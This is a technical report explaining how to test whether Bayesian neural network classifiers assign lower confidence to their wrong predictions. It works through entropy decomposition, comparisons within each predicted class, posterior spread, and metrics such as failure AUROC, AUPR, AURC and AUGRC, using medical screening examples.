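# Testing whether a Bayesian classifier's predicted probabilities separate its correct from its mistaken classifications

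## What does a Bayesian classifier report, and what is being tested?

A probabilistic classifier assigns a probability to each class an input might belong to. A Bayesian classifier computes those probabilities using Bayesian statistics. The kind that researchers now study most treats its parameters as uncertain and averages its predictions over many settings of them. Hospitals, engineers and scientists are interested in such models because a wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a low probability than when it looks certain.

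A screening classifier might read a patient's scan and output "diseased, 0.8". If a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients whose true condition doctors have since established, and it gets 100 of them wrong, the test is whether those 100 carry lower probabilities than the other 900. If they do, the hospital can send the doubtful cases to a doctor and act on the rest. If the wrong answers come out at 0.8 or 0.95 about as often as the right ones, the probability is useless for finding mistakes, though it may have other uses. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) describes the same use in a post office, which passes the zip codes its model is unsure of to a human sorter.

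The name "Bayesian network" is used for two different models. A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A graphical Bayesian network, which is what Judea Pearl meant when he coined the term in 1985, is a diagram of variables such as age, symptom and disease, connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it, and one can compute the probability of the disease given the symptoms from these tables. The tables usually hold fixed numbers, so the model outputs one probability with no spread around it, but a modeller can also place distributions over the table entries. This report mainly covers Bayesian neural networks and discusses graphical ones where they behave differently.

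### From prior to predictive probability

An ordinary neural network has one setting of its weights, and its output looks like a probability. Gal and Ghahramani warn that people often misread this output as the model's confidence. In their sketch of a two-class problem, a point far from all the training data gets class 1 with probability 1 because the one fitted curve is high there. Many other curves would also fit the training data, and some of them are low at that point.

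The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the curves and weigh them. One starts with a prior, a distribution $p(w)$ over the weights $w$ before any data come in. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Weight settings that make the training data probable gain, and the others lose. For a new input $x$, the predictive probability $p$ of the positive class is the average of what every weight setting gives, weighted by the posterior:

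$$p = p(y = 1 \mid x, D) = \int p(y = 1 \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Suppose a network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, which are equally probable before training, and the training data are three times as probable under A as under B. The posterior probabilities are then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If A gives the new patient a 0.9 chance of disease and B gives 0.5, the predictive probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which neither setting gives on its own.

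Real networks can have millions of weights, and nobody can solve the integral exactly. Practitioners therefore draw $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior, or from something that stands in for it, and take a plain average, the Monte Carlo form of the integral:

$$p \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m, \qquad p_m = p(y = 1 \mid x, w_m)$$

Most studies get the draws in one of four ways. Many networks randomly switch off units during training. Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's method, keeps doing this at prediction time, runs the same input through the network repeatedly, and averages the results. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it to be as close to the true posterior as its shape allows. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling moves through the space of weights so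 that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A deep ensemble, the method of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, 2016), averages the probabilities from several networks (five by default) trained from different random starting points.

Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors offered the ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian methods, though later writers have read it as a rough form of Bayesian averaging. Whether it counts as Bayesian matters less than the quality of the sampled networks. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that the usual variational approximations concentrate on one cluster of good weight settings and miss the others, so the sampled networks disagree less than they should. Long-run sampling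 is more faithful but takes far more computation. A test of the 0.8 therefore always tests the model and the approximation together. Whether averaging improves the number is a separate empirical question.

### Outcomes and confidence

To turn a probability into a decision one needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts "diseased" when $p$ is at least 0.5 and "healthy" otherwise. Comparing predictions with the true conditions gives four outcomes:

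| True condition | Predicted diseased | Predicted healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | True positive | False negative |
| Healthy | False positive | True negative |

"Positive" always refers to the disease here, never to whether the prediction was right. The mistakes are the false positives and the false negatives.

Confidence is the predictive probability of the predicted class. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, it is the larger of $p$ and $1 - p$. This agrees with the usual definition. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest class probability as confidence and one minus that value as the simplest uncertainty score. A patient with $p = 0.8$ is classified as "diseased" with confidence 0.8, and a patient with $p = 0.1$ is classified as "healthy" with confidence 0.9. If the second patient is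 in fact ill, the result is a false negative with a low $p$ but high confidence. Comparing raw values of $p$ between correct and mistaken predictions, without accounting for the predicted class, therefore makes this test invalid.

With a different threshold, the two definitions can give different values. A screening programme that needs to avoid missed cases might predict "diseased" when $p$ is at least 0.2. A patient at $p = 0.3$ then gets a positive result with a confidence of 0.3, while the highest class probability is 0.7.

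Separation is the degree to which correct predictions receive higher confidence than mistaken ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct at that confidence. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 0.8 confidence should be correct, and the other 20 or so are mistakes made at the same confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a method can therefore be well calibrated and still uninformative.

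### Two sources of uncertainty

Low confidence can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the inputs do not determine the class, as when two patients have indistinguishable scans but only one is ill. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. It is likely to arise when a scan comes from a type of machine absent from the training set.

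The boundary between the two kinds of doubt depends on the problem. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses match on both but differ in whether they sell in time, which looks like pure chance until someone adds the location. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention. It is still useful because, when classifying medical scans, a blood test might help with the first kind of doubt and more training scans with the second.

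The standard way to put numbers on the split uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For two classes,

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the convention in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, and is about 0.72 bits at $p = 0.8$. Applied to the averaged probability it gives the total entropy. One can also compute the entropy of each sampled network separately and then average, which gives the expected entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the class and the weights:

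$$\underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The exact formula uses expectations over the posterior. With a finite set of networks, plain averages replace these expectations, as described in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

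The table below shows the outputs of four sampled networks for each of four patients. The last column is the posterior spread, the standard deviation of the four outputs.

| Four outputs | Mean $p$ | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Posterior spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
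| 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

For the patient in the second row, each network outputs either 0.05 or 0.95. An output of 0.05 has entropy 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits, and by symmetry so does 0.95. The average over the four networks is therefore 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits of the total come from disagreement between them. For the patient in the first row, all four networks output 0.5, so there is no disagreement and the mutual information is zero. The mean output is 0.5 for both patients, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory ones.

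Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also interpret mutual information as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from learning the true label. If the second patient turns out to be diseased, the combined posterior probability of the two networks that gave 0.95 rises from 50% to 95%. Learning that the first patient is diseased would change nothing, since all four networks gave that outcome the same probability. One can make the same split with variances. A fifty-fifty outcome has a variance of 0.25, and for the second patient about 0.20 of that is the square of the posterior spread.

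These readings depend on assumptions that often fail. Haußmann and colleagues point out that expected entropy equals aleatoric uncertainty only if the individual networks are perfectly calibrated. They trained small networks on a standard toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points, after deleting the training points in a central square. The uncertainty inside that square is epistemic on any ordinary understanding, because restoring the missing points would remove it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, distinguished it from the uncertainty where the crescents overlap. With variational inference, much of the uncertainty inside the square was measured as aleatoric.

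Mutual information can also be low when networks plainly disagree, a weakness for which Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2023 critique by Wimmer and colleagues. In the third row of the table, two networks favour each class, as in the second row, but because each favours its class only weakly, the mutual information drops from 0.71 bits to 0.12. The patient in the fourth row also has a mutual information of 0.12 bits, even though no network favours "healthy".

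With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, total entropy adds nothing to confidence for finding mistakes. It falls steadily as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, so both measures rank patients by uncertainty in the same order. Expected entropy, mutual information and posterior spread can rank them differently, so they might help identify mistakes that confidence misses.

All five quantities are available before anyone knows the patient's true condition, so none of them can guarantee what that condition is. Four networks might all output a 0.95 probability of disease for a healthy patient. The confidence is then 0.95, the total entropy is 0.29 bits, the mutual information and the spread are both zero, and the prediction is wrong. How often this happens depends on the model and the patients, so we need cases with known labels to test whether any of these quantities can be used to identify the wrong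 predictions.

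## How should predicted probabilities be compared across the four outcomes?

The test sorts labelled cases into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, and compares the classifier's predicted probabilities between the groups. Some of the most natural comparisons show a gap even for a useless classifier.

### The procedure

1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training or tuning the model.
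2. Fix the decision threshold before looking at the results.
3. Average the sampled networks' outputs to get one $p$ per case, and assign each case to its group.
4. Plot the confidences in each group.
5. Give the number of cases in each group next to its plot.

The separation in step 1 has to apply to patients as well as scans, because a model trained on one scan of a patient may classify that patient's other scans unusually easily. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, built a classifier for eight findings on chest X-rays and let no patient appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Repeat measurements also make the groups look larger than they are. Islam, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*,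 tested a tool that screens for Parkinson's disease from webcam recordings. One of their test sets had 162 sessions from only 124 people.

The threshold should come from the decision that the model supports. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively on every woman with an estimated probability of 10% or above accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Whether that trade-off is right is a medical question that can't be settled with test-set statistics.

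Choosing the threshold that looks best on the test data also makes the model look more accurate than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a depression questionnaire. Choosing the cutoff this way overstated sensitivity (the share of ill people detected) by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and by 1.8 points with 1,000. A cutoff fixed in advance gave estimates that were right on average. The threshold also determines who belongs to each of the four groups. Raising it turns some true positives into false negatives and some false positives into true negatives, so anyone free to move it can make the plot look better.

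Each example's sampled probabilities need to be averaged before they are plotted. *Advancing Audio Emotion and Intent Recognition with Large Pre-Trained Models* (Porjazovski, Getman and colleagues, 2023) drew 500 weight settings for a speech classifier and averaged the 500 outputs for each recording into one probability. Plotting every draw as a separate point would have counted each recording 500 times and mixed differences between recordings with disagreement between weight settings.

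Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of $p$ separately for people with and without the disease. Cutting both distributions at the threshold gives the four groups. With few patients, the plot can show each one individually. *Bayesian Integration of Bronchoalveolar Lavage miRNAs and KL-6 in Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* draws each patient as a circle centred on the mean probability, with a radius proportional to the posterior spread. The circles are arranged in two columns by true diagnosis, and the cutoff at 0.5 divides them into the four outcomes.

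Smoothed density curves need more care because each curve usually has the same area, however many cases it represents. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives among 894 women. A density plot would give the 20 false negatives the same area as the 414 true positives. The smallest group limits what the test can establish, and it is often the one that matters most. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome category when estimating a model's overall performance. This study was well above that minimum, with 434 malignant tumours, but a study can meet it and still have too few false negatives to describe their probabilities well.

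### Gaps that the threshold creates

Suppose a classifier ignores the patient and draws $p$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, its true positives have an average $p$ of 0.75 and its false negatives an average of 0.25. This difference arises only because the threshold puts every ill patient with $p \geq 0.5$ in the first group and every other ill patient in the second, so reporting it would be accurate but uninformative. The same holds for false positives and true negatives.

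Switching from $p$ to confidence removes this artefact when the threshold is 0.5. The random classifier's four groups then all have an average confidence of 0.75, as they should.

True positives should be compared with false positives, since both lie above the threshold, and true negatives with false negatives, since both lie below it. If true positives have a higher $p$ than false positives, the threshold can't be the reason. *Deep-learning based detection of vessel occlusions on CT-angiography* compares true and false positives for a non-Bayesian network that looks for blocked arteries in suspected stroke. In one of its datasets, the median confidence was 0.90 for 47 true positives and 0.72 for 48 false positives.

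Comparisons within a predicted class also match what the user knows. A doctor who receives the output "diseased, 0.8" is looking at either a true positive or a false positive, and wants to know which. The doctor never has to tell a true positive from a false negative, because the model labels the first "diseased" and the second "healthy". Van Calster and colleagues make the same distinction between accuracy measures. Sensitivity is conditioned on the true condition, which nobody knows at the time of prediction, while the positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are right, is conditioned on the prediction.

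Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show that confidence can match accuracy overall but be far off for each predicted class. In their example, a classifier predicts disease 1 for half the patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. Its predictions are right 60% of the time overall, but its predictions of disease 1 are right only 20% of the time, while its predictions of disease 2 are always right. Gupta and Ramdas also found a milder version of this problem in a real image classifier. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy was close to the average confidence, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the model predicted one of the ten classes and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

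### What pooling hides

The most common plot pools all correct predictions and all mistakes. Even on the confidence scale, it can make a classifier look better at marking its errors than it is. Take an invented test of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Outcome | Cases | Mean $p$ | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive | 30 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
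| False negative | 40 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| True negative | 870 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The 930 correct predictions have a mean confidence of (60 × 0.80 + 870 × 0.96) / 930, or 0.95. The 70 mistakes have a mean of (30 × 0.78 + 40 × 0.88) / 70, or 0.84. The overall gap is 0.11, but it is only 0.02 among the 90 positive predictions, a third of which are wrong. A doctor with a positive result therefore learns almost nothing from its confidence about whether it is a false alarm. Confidence is more useful for the 910 negative predictions, where the gap is 0.08.

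The pooled gap is larger than either of these because it also reflects the mix of predictions. Negative predictions in this example have high confidence and are usually right, so they make up 94% of the correct group but only 57% of the mistakes. If every positive prediction had a confidence of 0.79 and every negative prediction 0.96, confidence would be useless for picking out errors within either predicted class, yet the pooled gap would still be about 0.06. More than half of the 0.11 pooled gap therefore arises because positive predictions are wrong more often, which the user could have learned from the error rates alone.

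The pooled gap also depends on the share of ill patients in the test set. If half of the 1,000 patients were ill, and the model performed as before on both ill and healthy patients, there would be about 300 true positives, 200 false negatives, 17 false positives and 483 true negatives. The mean confidence within each of these four groups would not change, so the gaps within the predicted classes would still be 0.02 and 0.08, but the pooled gap would shrink from 0.11 to 0.03. This matters because researchers often balance their test sets, as Islam and colleagues did with one of theirs, while the people who would use a screening tool are mostly healthy.

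Real data with rare positives tend to have the same lopsided structure. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) reports that models trained on such data mostly learn to predict the majority class with high certainty. *Using beta binomials to estimate classification uncertainty for ensemble models* gives a drug-screening example in which 12.3% of 13,331 observations were positive for blocking a particular enzyme. The model's negative predictions were rarely wrong, but more than 80% of its positive predictions near the threshold were wrong. Porjazovski and colleagues pooled the two predicted classes in their plots and found lower average confidence among the mistakes. Without a split by predicted class, we can't tell how much of that difference arises because the mistaken and correct classifications contain different proportions of positive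 and negative predictions.

Comparisons within the true class are still useful for describing the model, though not for guiding its users. In the invented example, the 40 ill patients the model missed have a mean $p$ of 0.12, far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would probably catch few of them, so the model's maintainers should look for something it fails to detect, such as an early stage of the disease. If the missed patients had clustered at 0.45, a lower threshold might have been enough.

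These comparisons can't show whether a user could find the mistakes. A doctor reviewing the negative results would compare missed patients with true negatives, and average confidence is lower for the missed patients (0.88 against 0.96), as it should be. Comparing missed patients with detected ones (0.80) makes the separation look worse than it is. Among healthy patients, the comparison makes it look better than it is, because the 0.18 gap between true negatives and false positives is mostly the general difference between negative and positive predictions.

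### Thresholds other than 0.5

At a threshold of 0.5, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1 for both predicted classes. At ADNEX's 10% threshold, it ranges from 0.1 to 1 for positive predictions but is always above 0.9 for negative ones. A pooled comparison at that threshold shows little beyond which class the model predicted, so splitting by predicted class is essential.

Positive predictions should be ranked by $p$ and negative ones by $1 - p$. Distance from the threshold gives the same order within each class. The highest class probability no longer equals confidence here and would rank the predictions wrongly. At the 10% threshold, women with $p = 0.12$ and $p = 0.6$ are both predicted positive, but their highest class probabilities are 0.88 and 0.6, so the first prediction would look safer even though its $p$ is only just above the threshold. Entropy has the same fault.

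*Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) raises a related objection to treating 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty when positives are rare. It argues that most predictions then sit near the base rate, so a case at 0.5 already stands out as a likely positive, and flagging it as highly uncertain is misleading. The objection holds for deciding whether to act on a case, but less well for uncertainty about its class. If the base rate is 2%, a patient at 0.5 has 25 times the usual risk and clearly needs attention. But if the probability is accurate, that patient is as likely to be healthy as ill, and half of such positive predictions will be wrong.

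### Does posterior spread add anything?

Many studies compare posterior spread, rather than confidence, between correct and mistaken predictions, and find more spread among the mistakes. This finding alone is weak evidence that spread is informative, because spread depends heavily on $p$.

The reason is in how a network produces a probability. It first computes a score $z$, which can be any number, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with $p = 1 / (1 + e^{-z})$. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If the sampled networks' scores vary with a small standard deviation $\sigma_z$, the spread of their probabilities is roughly

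$$\sigma_p \approx p\,(1 - p)\,\sigma_z$$

With $\sigma_z = 0.5$, the spread in predicted probability is about 0.125 at $p = 0.5$, 0.045 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.99$. The first spread is 25 times the last, even though the networks' scores vary equally in all three cases. Mistakes are usually more common near 0.5, so they will tend to have more spread even if the variation in scores between networks is unrelated to error.

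Islam and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the spread of the Parkinson's tool's predictions, and called it low when it was under 1.5 percentage points. Spread varied with $p$ and was small near 0 and 1. None of the predictions with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.4 had low spread, and 58% had more than 3 points. Accuracy fell from 87.4% in the low-spread group to 66.7% in the group with the most spread, which had only 21 sessions, but differences in $p$ alone could explain that decline.

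Testing whether spread adds information beyond $p$ requires comparing predictions with the same $p$. Four networks that output 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.8, as do four that all output 0.8, but only the first set has any spread. If "diseased" predictions of the first kind are wrong more often than those of the second, spread is informative. With a well-specified Bayesian model and exact averaging, they would not be wrong more often, because $p$ would already account for all the information available to the model. Any gain from adding spread is therefore also a sign that the model is misspecified or the averaging is inexact.

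Li and Zhu (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Neural Network Performance Measurement*, propose a graphical version of this check. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and plot the average uncertainty of correct and wrong predictions in each bin. The plot is a good first look, but if the bins are wide, differences in confidence within a bin can still distort the comparison. Between confidences of 0.9 and 1, the largest possible spread falls from 0.3 to zero, so mistakes that cluster at the lower end of the bin can still have more spread. A further weakness is that their summary number averages the absolute differences across bins, so a bin where the correct predictions are the more uncertain ones counts in the model's favour.

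Regression avoids the bins. Let $c$ be the confidence and $s$ the posterior spread, and fit two logistic models of whether a prediction is correct:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{mistaken})} = a + b\,c$$

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{mistaken})} = a' + b'c + d\,s$$

The second model will always fit the data at least as well as the first, so the comparison has to use cases that neither model was fitted to. Cross-validation does this by fitting the models on most of the cases, scoring the rest, and repeating until every case has been scored. If the second model ranks mistakes no better than the first, spread adds nothing beyond what $p$ already shows. One should run the test separately for positive and negative predictions, because spread may otherwise appear to help only by indicating the predicted class. The models should also allow the effect of $c$ to be curved. Spread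 is itself roughly a curved function of $p$, so if the effect of $c$ is limited to a straight line, spread can appear to help only because it supplies the missing curvature.

Hauke and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their chest X-ray classifier, with 30 dropout passes per image and five-fold cross-validation. They measured failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen mistaken one. Confidence alone scored 0.74. Adding spread raised the score by 0.023, to 0.77, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.014 to 0.033. They computed the interval by resampling whole cases, because the eight findings from one X-ray are not independent of each other.

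The gain from adding spread is probably real, but it doesn't quite answer the question. The confidence values came from a single pass with dropout switched off, not from the average of the 30 passes. Spread therefore added the first information from the repeated passes, and the averaged $p$ might have given much of the same improvement. The regression also leaves out the predicted class.

An earlier study makes the first of these worries more serious. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) also used Monte Carlo dropout, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Spread was higher for wrong predictions and contained information that the ordinary single-pass output lacked. But for choosing which patients to refer to a doctor, the entropy of the averaged probability worked about as well as the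 spread, and the two measures gave similar judgements of which images were uncertain. Entropy at a threshold of 0.5 ranks cases exactly as confidence does, so most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging. The two measures could still complement each other, but only a regression on both would show whether they do.

### Two meanings of "true positive"

Some papers on failure prediction, the task of predicting which classifications are wrong, use the names of the four outcomes for something else. Li, Zheng and Zhang (2021), in *Identifying Incorrect Classifications with Balanced Uncertainty*, call a prediction "positive" when its uncertainty is below a cutoff. A true positive is then any correct prediction made with low uncertainty, whether the patient is ill or healthy. The left half of this table shows the usual meaning and the right half shows theirs:

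| Original task | Predicted diseased | Predicted healthy | | Failure prediction | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diseased** | True positive | False negative | | **Low uncertainty** | True positive | False positive |
| **Healthy** | False positive | True negative | | **High uncertainty** | False negative | True negative |

*Outlier-detection for reactive machine learned potential energy surfaces* reverses the second scheme. It deals with predicted energies in chemistry, and counts a large error with a large variance as a true positive because the aim is to detect errors. If a classifier calls an ill patient healthy with high uncertainty, the result is a false negative in the original task, a true negative under Li and colleagues' scheme, and a true positive under the chemistry paper's scheme.

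Rates with the same name differ just as much. In the invented example, the ordinary false positive rate is 30 out of 900 healthy patients, or 3%. If 50 of the 70 mistakes had low uncertainty, the false positive rate as Li and colleagues define it would be 50 out of 70, or 71%. The quickest way to tell which meaning a paper uses is to check the denominator, which is the number of healthy patients in the first case and the number of mistakes in the second. *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection* puts a U in front of the names of measures of the second kind, as in "USen" for sensitivity.

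## Which statistics measure the separation, and how sure can one be of them?

A plot of the confidences shows whether correct and mistaken predictions overlap, but comparing two models takes a number. Researchers use several, and they can disagree about the same predictions. Take an invented test of ten predictions, sorted from the most to the least confident, of which the third, seventh and ninth are wrong:

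| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Error rate up to this rank | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

### Counting pairs

Failure AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction outranks a random mistaken one, comes from counting pairs. One matches every correct prediction with every mistaken one and counts the pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half. The seven correct and three mistaken predictions make 21 pairs. Two correct predictions rank above the mistake in third place, five above the one in seventh and six above the one in ninth. So 13 pairs are in the right order, and the failure AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That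 curve plots the share of mistakes flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged by accident, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order.)

The count of 13 is also the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$, which statisticians have long used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. With $n_c$ correct and $n_e$ mistaken predictions,

$$\text{failure AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_c\, n_e}, \qquad U = R_c - \frac{n_c (n_c + 1)}{2}$$

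where $R_c$ is the sum of the correct predictions' ranks, counted from the least confident. Here $R_c$ is 10 + 9 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 41, and subtracting 28 leaves 13. Only the order of the confidences enters the formula. Squeezing all ten into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 would change nothing, provided they kept their order.

Pooling positive and negative predictions can inflate failure AUROC, just as it inflates the gap in average confidence, so one should compute the AUROC separately for each predicted class.

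Failure AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate. If each correct prediction in the example had ten identical copies, the failure AUROC would still be 0.62. This can make a high value look more useful than it is. Suppose a classifier makes 9,900 correct predictions and 100 mistakes, with a failure AUROC of 0.95. A reviewer working upwards from the least confident prediction would read, on average, 495 correct predictions (5% of them) before reaching a given mistake.

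The precision–recall version accounts for this. The reviewer again works up from the least confident prediction and, at each mistake, notes what share of the predictions read so far were mistakes (the precision). The average of these shares estimates the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPR. In the example, the reviewer finds the mistakes after two, four and eight predictions, with precisions of 1/2, 2/4 and 3/8, so the AUPR is 0.46. One can also treat the correct predictions as the ones to find, which gives 0.83 here. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls the two versions AUPR-Error and AUPR-Success. An AUPR is hard to interpret if the version isn't specified.

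Ordering predictions at random gives an AUPR-Error about equal to the error rate, so a value of 0.46 is modest when 30% of predictions are wrong but would be very good if 1% were. With ten copies of each correct prediction, the 0.46 in the example with 30% errors would drop to 0.08. As *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out, a model can therefore raise its AUPR either by identifying its mistakes better or by making more of them. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tries to detect faulty tool calls by language models, divides AUPR by the error rate to allow comparisons between models. This reduces the dependence on the error rate but doesn't remove it. In the example, copying the correct predictions raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.9.

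### The risk–coverage curve

A hospital that plans to act on confident predictions and refer the others to a doctor needs to know how often the predictions it acts on will be wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots this error rate, called risk, against coverage, the share of predictions accepted, starting from the most confident. The bottom row of the first table gives the curve for the ten predictions. Accepting six of them (60% coverage) gives a risk of 0.17, and accepting all ten gives 0.30.

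AURC is the area under this curve, so lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the average of the risks at every rank:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions. For the example this is 0.212. A random order would average 0.30, the overall error rate. The best possible order has the three mistakes at the bottom, which gives (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10, or 0.065. AURC can't reach zero unless the classifier makes no mistakes at all.

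Excess AURC subtracts this best value, leaving 0.147. The result still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to remove that effect and keep only the quality of the ranking. In a large test with error rate $e$, a random order has an excess AURC of $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. That is 0.25 when 30% of the predictions are wrong and 0.05 when 5% are, so equally useless confidences look five times better on the more accurate classifier. Excess AURC works well when the classifier stays the same, and *Better than Average* (2026) uses it to compare several methods of summarising the uncertainty of one image-segmentation model.

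A less obvious problem with AURC is that it weights confident mistakes heavily. A mistake at rank $k$ raises the error rate at that rank and every later one, so it adds $(1/k + \dots + 1/n)/n$ to AURC. In the example, the mistake in third place contributes 0.143 of the total 0.212, and the other two contribute 0.048 and 0.021. Moving a mistake from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, compared with 0.011 for moving one from ninth to tenth.

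Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose the generalised variant AUGRC to correct this. It counts accepted mistakes as a share of all predictions, where AURC counts them as a share of the accepted ones. Every step down the ranking then lowers the area by the same amount, $1/n^2$. The result depends only on failure AUROC and accuracy:

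$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{failure AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

For the ten predictions this is (8/21) × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045, or 0.125. It is the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence (counting half if the same prediction comes up twice). The table compares this example with two variations:

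| Ranks of the mistakes | Failure AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 9 | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.115 |
| 3, 7, 9, 10 | 0.79 | 0.222 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

With mistakes at ranks 1, 9 and 10, more pairs are in the right order than in the original example, yet AURC is much worse because the most confident prediction is wrong. Traub and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. A few very confident mistakes, out of 446, caused the difference, and their images were ambiguous or mislabelled. Anyone who reports AURC should therefore check the labels of the most confident mistakes. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed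 the top three of 13 confidence scores.

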